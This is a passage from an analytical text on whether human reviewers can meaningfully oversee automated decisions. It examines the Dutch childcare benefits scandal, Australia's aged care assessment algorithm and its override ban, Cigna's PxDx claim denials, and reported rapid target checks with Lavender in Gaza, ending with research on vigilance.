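The law also made no general exception for extreme cases. In 2004 the Council of State's advisory department had recommended a hardship clause, which would let officials depart from the rules when the result would be unacceptably harsh. The cabinet refused, essentially because it thought a department handling so many payments had to run like a machine. The *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, reports that the body representing the Dutch courts had also feared a flood of appeals. Parliament passed a clause that applied only to the test of a family's assets, and did not widen it until 2020.

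### The fraud label and the "1x1" tick

A parent who could not repay at once could ask for a personal payment plan. She would pay what she could afford for two years. The tax authority would then ask for no further instalments, although it could still withhold other benefits and tax refunds for three years. The authority refused this plan if it thought the debt had probably arisen from intent or gross negligence. The parent then had to repay the whole debt in 24 equal monthly instalments, which would be €375 each for the invented mother. If she fell behind, she could lose her car or home.

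Whether somebody meant to cheat is the sort of question that laws reserve for a person, but the Dutch House of Representatives' committee found little sign that officials had treated it that way. They applied the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. A later check of a random sample found it unjustified by present-day standards in 94 percent of cases, because officials had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence or had not told the parent the grounds. The files in those cases could not support the accusation, though this does not prove that all those parents were innocent. Officials often gave the label to parents who reported late that their childcare had ended. In many cases no second official took part in the refusal.

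In February 2016 someone in the department proposed giving the label by default, without verification, to any parent who had to repay more than €3,000. The aim was to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans more quickly. Amnesty International, citing the committee, presents this as established practice, but the committee described only a proposal and did not know what had become of it. If the department adopted it, the size of the debt replaced any inquiry into intent, and an official who refused a plan was only applying the €3,000 threshold.

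The evidence is firmer for a tick-box labelled "1x1", a field in a database of fraud signals that officials consulted when handling suspected cases. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) analysed the scandal with methods engineers use to study accidents in complex systems. According to this analysis, the tick meant that a person's case needed further assessment. Staff at the national debt collection centre had been misinformed and thought it meant verified fraud, so they refused these people a personal payment plan.

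Enbergs and colleagues drew on PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021), a report produced for the tax authority. PwC describes the tick slightly differently, as a mark that sent any debt to a collection team working outside the automatic process. The tick did not record a finding of fraud in either account. The benefits department entered 9,084 people in the database from 2014 to 2019, and 4,108 of them had the tick. PwC estimates from a sample of 450 files that about 1,000 of them were refused a payment plan or a debt settlement, though some may have been refused for other reasons.

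Under the department's procedure, an official first had to establish whether the person had received too much money, and only then whether this was due to intent or gross negligence. Misreading the tick led collection staff to skip the second step, and sometimes both. The official who entered the tick expected an assessment to follow, but the one who read it believed the assessment had already been done. Each could then have said that the other had made the decision, when nobody had decided that the parent was a fraudster.

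Telling collection staff to use their judgment would not have solved this, because they thought they were respecting a colleague's judgment. They needed to know what the mark meant, who had made it and on what evidence, but they could not reliably find this in the database. Enbergs and colleagues found that several divisions registered and changed signals there under different standards, so caseworkers could not see who had entered, altered or acted on a signal.

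### How suspicion produced more suspicion

The benefits department also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Once someone was on the list, one of several risk models would flag any new signal about them, which then went to a caseworker. Until 2019 the tax authority used data from the list to train and test those models.

Enbergs and colleagues call this a runaway feedback loop, a process that amplifies its own effects. Suppose two parents make the same small mistake every year, but only one is on the list. Officials check her file repeatedly and find the mistake, while nobody checks the other parent's. In the records, people like her now appear to make more mistakes. A model built on those records will pick out more people who resemble her, and officials will find mistakes in some of their files too. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years,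 which left plenty of time for the loop to operate.

Each caseworker in this loop might have examined the file conscientiously and found a real error. The distortion came from how files were selected, which no caseworker could see from a single case. A manager could have detected it by checking a random sample of people who were not on the list. Enbergs and colleagues do not estimate how many false accusations the loop produced, so their account is better evidence that the hazard exists than of how large it is.

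Suspicion by association could also enter the selection process through the CAF team's files. In February 2014 the anti-fraud managers decided to add these files to the sources for choosing whom to check, so guesses about a childcare provider's clients could influence later selections.

### Checks that had to pay for themselves

After the Bulgarian fraud, the Ministry of Finance drew up a business case that gave the benefits department €25 million a year for extra checks. The department had to earn the money back every year by reducing the benefits it awarded incorrectly. This arrangement lasted until 2019.

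The money paid for about 100 full-time posts from April 2014 and for new monitoring teams. Those teams also reviewed the applications that the risk classification model selected, so the people who were supposed to correct the model's mistakes worked in a unit whose budget depended on finding parents' mistakes.

To meet the business case, the department also moved staff from handling objections, the parents' main protection, to monitoring in the last months of 2018. In December, on her second day in the post, its new director had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks.

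It is hard to say how far the target influenced individual decisions. Gerard Blankestijn, the department's director when the business case began, testified that the savings came from ordinary work, such as refusing applicants who did not live in the Netherlands. Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister at the time, said that there would have been a perverse incentive if officials had treated the business case as a target. The director deferred those objections, which suggests that officials were treating it as a target by 2018.

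### The last check was also deferential

A parent could object to the benefits department, then appeal to a district court and finally to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes. The department handled objections slowly and without enough independence from the official who had made the first decision. The nearly 93,000 applications that the model selected led to 3,700 objections but only 334 court appeals.

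The Venice Commission reports that some parents won in the district courts, but the tax authority appealed and the Division confirmed the all-or-nothing rule. The Division relied on a section of the benefits act under which a person owes "the entire amount of the recovery". That section requires a parent to repay whatever the authority is entitled to recover, but does not specify how to calculate that amount. The €9,000 demand in the example also assumes that a parent who cannot prove full payment is entitled to no allowance. The Division accepted that assumption too, and in June 2016 it explained at length that neither the tax authority nor the courts could consider whether the result was proportionate.

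The department and the courts could now each cite the other in support of the strict reading. The department had chosen that reading in 2009 and asked the courts to confirm it. In the 2016 case, its representatives told the judges that the law left the department no choice, and the judges agreed.

In December 2012 Weekers approved a plan to reclaim only the unpaid contributions from the clients of one childminding agency, De Appelbloesem. Two days later the Division upheld a full repayment by one of those parents. His officials then advised him that the milder plan was no longer possible, and he gave it up. He told the committee that he "did not feel able to derogate from the law" as the highest court had interpreted it. As a minister he could have proposed a change to the law, but nobody put such a proposal to him and he did not ask for one.

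On 23 October 2019 the Division reversed its position and held that the tax authority could base the allowance on the costs a parent had actually paid and must weigh the consequences for the family. Parliament had not changed the relevant provisions, so the judges could have adopted this interpretation years earlier.

In the judges' defence, Parliament had considered a general hardship clause and not adopted one, so a judge might reasonably have concluded that it wanted a strict system. The tax authority also seems to have withheld its general instructions from the case files it gave the courts. Still, the judges were less constrained than the caseworkers, who would have been disobeying the highest court, the Division itself, if they had ignored the rule.

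### How much of the blame belongs to the algorithm

Accounts of the scandal disagree about the role of the risk classification model partly because the investigations had different scopes. Amnesty International concentrated on the model, which it called a "small but important" part of the affair, but did not attribute all of the harm to it. The 2020 committee blamed the legislature, the administration and the courts. Risk profiles were outside its remit, so the fact that it said relatively little about the model is not evidence that the model was harmless.

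*Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), the report of a second parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, concluded that all three branches of government had been blind to the injustice. It traced the harm first to badly made laws that did not distinguish fraud from mistakes. It also found that officials had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment when they used data to look for fraud, and that sharing unsubstantiated risk scores had made matters worse.

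The model probably played a secondary role. The department adopted the all-or-nothing rule in 2009, four years before the model came into use, and people, rather than software, singled out the parents in CAF 11. According to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, the model selected more than 80,000 individuals, of whom about 5,500 are also recognised victims of the scandal. That is roughly one in eight of the 44,000 or so people who have received compensation. This share is only a rough guide to the model's role, because some of the 5,500 may have been harmed in other ways, and officials also used the risk scores for purposes other than choosing files to check.

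The all-or-nothing repayment rule and the fraud label account for most of the severity. Without the model, the tax authority would have found parents to investigate by other means, and the hypothetical mother would still have owed €9,000. If the model had been used but the repayment rule had not existed, she would have owed €270, though she might still have suffered a discriminatory selection and a delayed payment. The model helped determine which parents were exposed to the rule and the label, and a later government analysis found that the people it selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

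### How many victims there were

Nobody has a reliable count of the victims. When the government decided in 2020 to compensate them, it expected several thousand. It promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wrongly accused of fraud, and by the autumn of 2021 about 42,000 people had come forward.

The 44,000 parents who eventually received compensation may include many who were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC based on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos. The sources said that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims, which would leave at most about 24,000 who were. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the claim but said that it could not reach a well-founded conclusion without reassessing every file.

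The dispute concerns parents who qualified because the tax authority had supposedly stopped their allowance without sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. Records showed that many of them had received such letters, and the government's audit service confirmed in 2026 that the records were accurate. According to NRC's sources, the responsible ministers knew the records existed but would not let officials assessing claims use them, because they feared appearing to treat parents unfairly again. The ministry says people widely assumed the records were incomplete, so the government chose to believe parents who said they had received no letter. Officials were again not allowed to consult evidence that could have changed their decisions in individual cases, although this time the error favoured the claimant.

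## Checking whether the reviewer is allowed to disagree

The Dutch caseworkers had no power to depart from the all-or-nothing rule, so more time or better training would not have helped them soften it. An investigator should therefore find out what a reviewer may lawfully change before asking how carefully the reviewer works. This usually means checking several sources. A statute names the person who decides, and rules made under it may fix how that person must decide. A manual explains how the organisation wants staff to apply the rules, and the software they use offers only some choices.

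A statute that says an official must "decide" may also prescribe how, and the official then has only as much power as that method leaves. The official can use judgment if the rules list considerations to weigh, but not if they assign every combination of facts to one result without an exception. In practice, the manual or the software interface can also block choices that the law allows, or appear to offer choices that it forbids.

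Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) is a digital questionnaire that aged care assessors complete about an older person's health and daily life. Since 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act took effect, an algorithm in the tool has determined how much ongoing government-funded help the person gets at home. It assigns one of eight levels in the new Support at Home programme, places the person in a more basic programme or finds them ineligible. An assessment delegate, who has the power under the Act to approve care, then approves the result. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO).

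### The Act, the rules, the manual and the screen

Emails and drafts that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe the Act, the rules and the manual. The department's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* describes the screen.

| Where to look | What it provides | Power left over the ongoing home-support level |
|---|---|---|
| Aged Care Act 2024, section 78 | Delegates decide a person's classification level, following criteria, methods or procedures in the rules | Whatever the rules leave |
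| Aged Care Rules 2025, section 81-10 | Criteria for each level | None, on the department's reading |
| Assessment manual, version 8.1 | Overrides only for short-term care and residential care | None |
| The assessor's screen | One button to accept the outcome and another to override it | The software permits a change of level, but the user guide forbids it |

According to the user guide, the software lets an assessor move a client from one ongoing level to another, but "assessors must not undertake this action" and delegates must not approve it. Assessors also may not override a finding of ineligibility to give someone continuing help at home. Someone who read only the first row, or saw only that the override button works, would miss these restrictions and conclude that a person decides.

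Assessors may override the output to recommend a short course of restorative care, end-of-life care, transition care or a place in a residential home, but these overrides don't cover ongoing levels. The override rate, the share of all reviewed outputs that reviewers change, could therefore look healthy even if no assessor had ever corrected an ongoing level. An auditor would have to count ongoing levels separately.

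The department's descriptions of who decides changed within weeks. In an email of 14 October 2025, Rachel Blackwood, an assistant secretary at the department, wrote that "in practice" assessment delegates would make the classification decisions, using the information in the tool. In talking points prepared at the end of that month for phone calls to the organisations that employ assessors, officials wrote that an assessor recommending ongoing home support had to accept the tool's outcome because the criteria in the rules were "prescriptive". They also drafted answers to likely questions. One question began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The prepared answer did not deny this, but cited the data behind the algorithm and the judgment assessors use when filling in the questionnaire.

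By December the public wording was plainer. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administrative actions* (2025) lists classification decisions for ongoing home support as automated. It also lists those for ongoing residential care, which a different algorithm makes, and says that delegates make the rest. This description is more accurate, because a delegate who may not choose the level has at most formal authority over it, like the clerk in the vehicle-licensing office.

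### Whether the ban comes from the law or the manual

The department could restore assessors' power to change a level by rewriting a few pages of the manual, unless the ban comes from the Act and the rules, in which case the law would have to change.

Scarr (2026) objected in *Senate Speech* that section 81-10 does not mention overriding assessments. He sits on the Senate committee that scrutinises such rules, and he said that nothing put before it had suggested that guidelines would stop assessors from overruling the tool. HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, also describes the ban as a retreat from earlier promises that assessors could override the tool.

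However, the department's reading works without the word "override". If the Act requires a delegate to follow the rules, and the rules define who belongs at each level, a delegate who picks another level breaks the law even without an explicit ban. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later agreed that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions. Scarr's objection is stronger as a complaint about scrutiny. Parliament's committee could read the criteria without noticing that they would remove a clinician's discretion, because that effect depends on how they combine with section 78.

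The rules also leave out part of the calculation. In the released papers, officials explain that the algorithm considers what a person can do, how far existing help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities. According to a departmental email of 19 October 2025, also among the papers, the algorithm has three layers, and the rules set out the first two but not the regression equations behind the third. A regression equation gives each factor a numerical weight, estimated from past data. A delegate could not have worked out the full result by hand from the rules, so she had to accept a calculation that she could not completely check.

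### The case for binding assessors

The department's main argument against letting assessors override the result is fairness between clients. Two people with the same needs should get the same help whichever assessor visits them, and a power to override would let a generous assessor give one of them more. Funds are limited, so extra money for that client could mean less for someone who is waiting. Restricting discretion also protects people whose assessor might be prejudiced or strict.

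Officials also say that assessors still exercise judgment, but earlier, when they answer the tool's questions. This is partly true. For one question, about how a client gets to places beyond walking distance, the assessor must choose between "without help", "with some help" and "completely unable". A proud man may insist that he manages alone while his daughter shakes her head, and a good assessor will notice and ask more. Assessors also decide when to use any of the 11 clinical tests in the IAT, such as those for memory or mobility.

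But an assessor who controls the answers does not control how much each answer counts. Suppose a woman's illness is progressing fast and every answer about her present condition is correct. An experienced assessor may know that the resulting level will be too low within weeks, but has no wrong answer to correct. Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) reports assessors' complaint that the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement. The complaint is fair in a case like this, because their judgement of what the facts add up to has no effect on the ongoing level, which leaves them with a job closer to skilled data entry.

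The officials' draft answers do not meet this objection. When asked whether the calculation would take account of hardship or other extenuating circumstances, they listed the algorithm's three layers, none of which is hardship as such. They also said assessors could not override the outcome for First Nations people, and suggested culturally appropriate tests within the tool instead. Consistency is fair only if the people who receive the same level are alike, and a questionnaire can compare them only on the questions it includes.

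The ban may also have led some assessors to hide their disagreement. HelloCare's article, which draws on posts in a Facebook group for home care workers, mentions an assessor and delegate who described manipulating the tool's inputs. One anonymous account can't establish how common this is, but it shows a weakness in the department's plan to monitor outcomes and refine the algorithm. When an assessor enters a false answer to get a suitable level, the algorithm appears to have worked. An honest override would have recorded that the level was wrong and why. The assessor must also tick a box on every page confirming that the information is correct, so getting round the ban this way means confirming something false.

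### Why the review figures do not give an error rate

An older person who disagrees with the level has 28 days after receiving the decision to ask the department in writing to reconsider it. According to Aged Care Guide, reviewers of these requests affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing.

Reviewers therefore changed 132 of the 224 decisions that they either upheld or altered, or 59 percent. We can't infer the tool's overall error rate from this figure, because the people who asked for a review were not a random sample. Most of them presumably thought their level was too low, and those with strong cases had the most reason to persist. Suppose the tool classified 100,000 people and 224 of them took a review to the end. The same review figures would be consistent with an error rate of about 0.1 percent if everyone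 else's level was correct, or about 10 percent if one in ten of the others also had the wrong level but never complained.

A reviewer may change a decision even if the algorithm worked correctly, because the assessor recorded something incorrectly or the applicant supplied new medical evidence. An affirmed decision may still give the person an unsuitable level. If the criteria in the rules bind the department's reviewers as they bind its delegates, a reviewer can correct the answers and run the calculation again but cannot reject a correct calculation because its result is bad. So some of the 92 affirmed decisions may be the cases that worry assessors.

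The withdrawals add more uncertainty, because some applicants may have got what they wanted through a new assessment and others may have been too ill or tired to continue. To estimate the error rate, experienced assessors would need to examine a random sample of clients, including those who had not complained, without seeing the tool's result.

### What the department had tested

Aged Care Guide also reports evidence from a Senate hearing that nobody trialled the algorithm before it was introduced. The department uses "trial" in a different sense and points to the 22,000 live trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that it used to revise the algorithm.

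The 2023 exercise was a three-month pilot that began in April and produced 22,002 completed assessments. It was mainly meant to collect data for refining a classification system. The department hired Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, to judge whether the data were fit for that purpose, and the firm's report is among the released papers. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a system running alongside funding assessments in 2024–25, and did not review the modelling. It thought it prudent for such systems to run for a while without directly affecting anyone's funding.

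The firm also called the possibility that a human would still make the final funding decision "an important consideration in our review and limitation of our opinion". It did not examine whether the system would work well enough without that person. The pilot is therefore weak support for a rule that requires assessors to accept the outcome.

Even with 22,000 participants, the pilot produced limited evidence about some groups. Assessors used the incontinence and depression tests with fewer than 3 percent of participants each, or under about 660 people. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for those tests. Assessors also rarely used the memory and cognition tests in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them.

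According to an analysis published by Aged Care Insite, no studies show how accurately integrated assessments of this kind predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them, and the errors of the 11 clinical tests compound when the tool combines them. If each test had a 5 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one error in all 11 would be about 43 percent. That is an upper estimate of the problem under this assumption, because assessors use only the tests a client needs and errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out. The lack of outcome studies is the more serious criticism, because without them neither the department nor its critics can say how often the tool assigns the right level.

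### The Senate's bill and the Ombudsman's report

Opposition to the ban grew quickly. In February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the minister, Sam Rae, whether the changes were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported it in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), calling human oversight essential.

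On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to restore the override. The Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored it together, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill would let a qualified assessor overturn the outcome if they found that the tool had understated someone's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. HelloCare (2026) reported before the vote that the bill would also require notices to explain how the department had used the tool, and would let people assessed since November 2025 seek a new assessment.

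As described, this power would let an assessor raise a level that was too low, but it would add no power to lower one that was too high. That fits the complaints but doesn't address the department's worry about limited funds, because every use of the power would either raise the cost or move a client up the queue. The Greens say that the algorithm consistently underestimates people's needs, and the industry body Ageing Australia says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Such examples can prove that errors happen, but not how often. Ageing Australia also represents care providers, who have a financial interest in their clients' funding.

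The government made a concession around the time of the vote, but SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) reported that critics were still angry. A bill that has passed the Senate must also pass the House of Representatives. In late October, the Ombudsman still described the law as one under which assessors could not replace the tool's decisions.

The Ombudsman's report appeared on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises its main finding as that the department administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had to keep a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and members of the public could not find out how the answers they gave had produced it. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on automated decisions,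 and said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it.

The person who wrote the email of 19 October had said a year earlier that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. These statements are compatible, because experts can follow a set of rules and regression equations if they have them, but the equations were missing from the rules. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, 20 days before the report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not yet sure that outsiders could use it to reproduce a person's result.

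The Ombudsman noted that the disputed trials predated both the current law and the current version of the tool. The investigation did not determine whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how many people had received a wrong one. Its findings therefore concern power and openness, and they would stand even if the algorithm were fairly accurate. An assessor who could see that a result was unsuitable would still have had no authority to correct it.

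The Ombudsman recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when an outcome was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department noted the recommendation and referred to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the system sets levels and priorities, and plans to publish the results in the first half of 2027.

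The new route will restore some human authority only if the final decision-maker is allowed to depart from the criteria in section 81-10. Even then, whom it helps will depend on what counts as exceptional and who can start the process. If the older person must apply after receiving a bad result, the route will miss people who are too unwell to complain or don't know that their assessor disagreed. Under the Ombudsman's proposal, a delegate could act before the notice went out.

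### Signs that the power exists only on paper

The easiest sign to find that a reviewer cannot disagree is a missing override button. An investigator should ask a reviewer to demonstrate a change on a test case, because managers sometimes describe a function that the software does not have. If there is no button, the reviewer may still be able to change the result by telephone or on paper, so the investigator should ask how the last such change was made. A working button, such as the one on the IAT's screen, is weak evidence that the reviewer is allowed to disagree.

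A closed list of reasons can have much the same effect. If no option amounts to "this result is wrong for this person", a reviewer must either misdescribe the case or accept the output. The list of results the reviewer may choose needs the same attention. For restorative care, the IAT's user guide lists three specific reasons and "Other", followed by a box for an explanation, so an assessor can record almost any reason but is restricted in where they may send the client.

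Sign-off by a superior is more ambiguous. A second opinion can prevent favouritism, and a reviewer who can persuade a superior still has some influence. The reviewer loses that influence if the superior must refuse, as an IAT delegate must when an assessor changes an ongoing level. The investigator should therefore ask the same questions about the superior's powers and request examples of disagreements the superior approved.

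A duty to follow the output matters more than all of these because it makes the button, the reasons and the superior's opinion irrelevant. The law may not call it a duty, but typically creates it with wording such as "must", "in accordance with" or "prescriptive". It may become clear only when someone reads a statute and its rules together. One way to find it is to invent a case in which every recorded fact is true but the result is plainly unsuitable, and ask who could lawfully change the result. With the IAT, the assessor must accept the level. The delegate can request a correction within 42 days, but only of an error, and this case contains none. The older person can seek a review, but the reviewer may have to apply the same criteria.

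## Checking whether the reviewer has enough time

A reviewer who may lawfully reject an automated output still needs time to find out whether it is wrong. An investigator can often settle this with arithmetic before interviewing anyone:

- Hours needed = number of cases × minutes for a proper examination ÷ 60
- Hours available = number of reviewers × hours each one spends on review

If properly examining every case would take far more hours than the reviewers have, they cannot have examined most cases properly, however conscientious they are. Having enough time does not prove that they examined the cases properly, because they may not have used it well.

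The number of cases and the staff hours usually come from the organisation's records. The minutes needed per case are harder to establish, since a hard-pressed manager may define a proper examination as whatever the staff have time for. A better method is to list what a reviewer would have to read to reach a different result, then time experienced people on ordinary cases without showing them the system's output. Contracted hours can also overstate the time available for review, because a full-time employee may spend a third of the week on meetings, training and telephone calls.

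### 300,000 denials at Cigna

Cigna is a US health insurer that covers or administers plans for about 18 million people. In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, published an investigation with The Capitol Forum into a Cigna process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the diagnosis on a bill with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers the billed test or treatment necessary. If the diagnosis is on the list, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who signs the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

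At that speed, 300,000 claims take 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours. A full-time doctor works about 320 hours in two months, so the reported reviewing time for all these denials amounts to less than a third of one doctor's job. Longer examinations would have required many more people:

| Time per claim | Total hours | Full-time doctors for two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds (reported) | 100 | 0.3 |
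| 10 seconds | 833 | 2.6 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 16 |
| 10 minutes | 50,000 | 156 |

Ten minutes is an assumed time for opening a patient's file, reading the relevant notes and comparing them with the coverage policy. Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the number of claims each doctor handled also limits the average time per claim. A company spreadsheet listed 121,000 PxDx cases for one medical director, Cheryl Dopke, in January and February 2022, and former Cigna doctors said that these figures counted denials. If she had spent 320 hours on these claims alone, she would have had an average of 9.5 seconds for each. Two colleagues handled more than 80,000 and 63,000 cases.

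A low average review time can also include a few careful reviews. One former Cigna doctor said of signing denials in batches, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," or 0.2 seconds each. If doctors signed 99 percent of the claims at this rate and spent 100 seconds on each of the rest, the average would still be about 1.2 seconds. About 3,000 patients would then have had a short review, and the other 297,000 would have had none. An investigator should therefore ask for the spread of review times and how many files reviewers opened.

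Cigna defends PxDx on its website, saying that it covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that Cigna automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks this way, and that PxDx denials are less than 1 percent of all its claims. Cigna also says that the review doesn't stop anyone from receiving care because it takes place after treatment, and that a doctor whose claim is denied can correct the diagnosis code and resubmit the claim. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides of that lawsuit filed, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before approving a denial.

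The 94 percent figure does not show how carefully doctors reviewed the denials, because no doctor needed to see the claims that Cigna paid. The company's stronger point is that the task is narrow. If a medical director only has to confirm that two codes do not match, ten seconds may be enough, and three doctors could have done the work. But the software has already made that comparison. A doctor can add to it only by considering what the codes leave out, and most of that is in the patient's file.

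Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency in 2021. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An independent reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had evidently considered the records and still reached an odd conclusion, so ten minutes per claim would not have guaranteed a good decision. Few patients get as far as van Terheyden did. Cigna estimated in one internal document that 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

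Members of Cigna health plans sued the company in California in July 2023. They alleged that their plans promised a decision by a medical director. Cigna replied that doctors did make the decisions, because they used the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California had to assume that the members' allegations were true when it ruled in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It also observed that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

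The court dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the members had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. It also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the remaining claims because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that PxDx had not handled their bills. Those claims concern how Cigna made its decisions, and they fall under federal employee benefits law and California unfair competition law.

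No court has yet established how long the doctors spent. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the parties filed in August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of members, and 11 January 2027 for Cigna's response. The existing timetable put the trial in November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut, and the two share witnesses.

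### Reported checks on targets in Gaza

Journalists have also reported checks lasting only seconds in decisions about whom to bomb. In April 2024 +972 Magazine published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, which he described as an AI system that the Israeli army used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. In an extract reprinted by Longreads (2024), one source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male, and said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the investigation, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, its list held as many as 37,000 people at one point, and Israeli intelligence knew that it was only 90 percent accurate. The sources are anonymous, and Fortune said it could not verify their claims.

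Checking all 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would have taken about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work for one person. At half an hour each, it would have taken 18,500 hours. What officers reportedly checked is at least as troubling as how long they took. If the 90 percent figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Confirming that a target was male could remove women from the list, but it could not show that a man was not a militant, however long the officer spent on it.

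The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. According to The Washington Times (2024), the IDF said that they do not use an AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives", that information systems are merely tools for analysts, and that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the IDF's description of Lavender as "simply a database", not a list of confirmed operatives they could attack. The IDF also told the Guardian that they direct strikes only at military targets and military operatives.

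The two sides contradict each other directly about what Lavender does, but less directly about time, because an order to examine every target independently does not establish how long analysts spent doing so. Records of when analysts opened and approved each file would be much better evidence than the army's statement or an anonymous recollection. The Conversation mentions an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence officer said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, suggests that automation bias, pressure to produce targets and tired analysts probably all contributed to hurried checks. This is an informed guess, and it depends on the disputed reports being right.

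### Why automation makes the shortage worse

Organisations often introduce automation to save labour, yet it can affect every part of the review-time calculation for the worse.

Automation can create cases that nobody would otherwise have opened. Before PxDx, Cigna paid many small claims without question, because having a nurse and a doctor process a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. According to a presentation ProPublica obtained, the change was expected to produce more than 17,800 additional denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs. If a doctor spent ten minutes on each of those denials, they would take almost 3,000 hours a year.

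The saving is about $135 per denial, which is less than the few hundred dollars the older procedure could cost. The plan therefore made financial sense only if no one examined the claims that way. Cigna added the test. Alan Muney, the doctor who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that manually reviewing every rejection would be an "administrative hassle". It would also have meant hiring many more medical directors.

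Automation can also raise the average time that the remaining cases need. In an interview with a ProPublica reporter, OPB, a public broadcaster in Oregon, raised Cigna's argument that automatic processing gives medical directors time for more complex reviews. This is a benefit if the company lets them keep that time. Suppose an office receives 90 easy cases that take two minutes each and 10 hard ones that take 20. The work takes 380 minutes, an average of 3.8 minutes per case. If the office automates the easy cases but still allows 3.8 minutes for each of the others, its staff have 38 minutes for 200 minutes of work. The hard cases are also the ones where a person's judgment was most likely to matter. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), where she observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator.

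An organization may cut reviewers from its budget before it knows how much reviewing there will be. Robodebt's planners, for example, counted on savings that left almost no officers to handle the replies to 20,000 letters a week. Productivity targets can also leave the remaining staff too little time for each case. An investigator should ask for the original business case and check how many minutes per case it assumed, because a figure of zero means that the review was planned as a formality from the start.

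### Why attention fails even when there is time

Even if an employer provides ten minutes per case, the reviewer may miss errors. Psychologists have known some of the reasons since the 1940s.

Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. In the experiments he published as *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people spent two hours watching a pointer step around a blank dial once per second, and had to press a key when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. The jumps were easy to see and the task did not get harder, but people had been watching for too long with very little to report.

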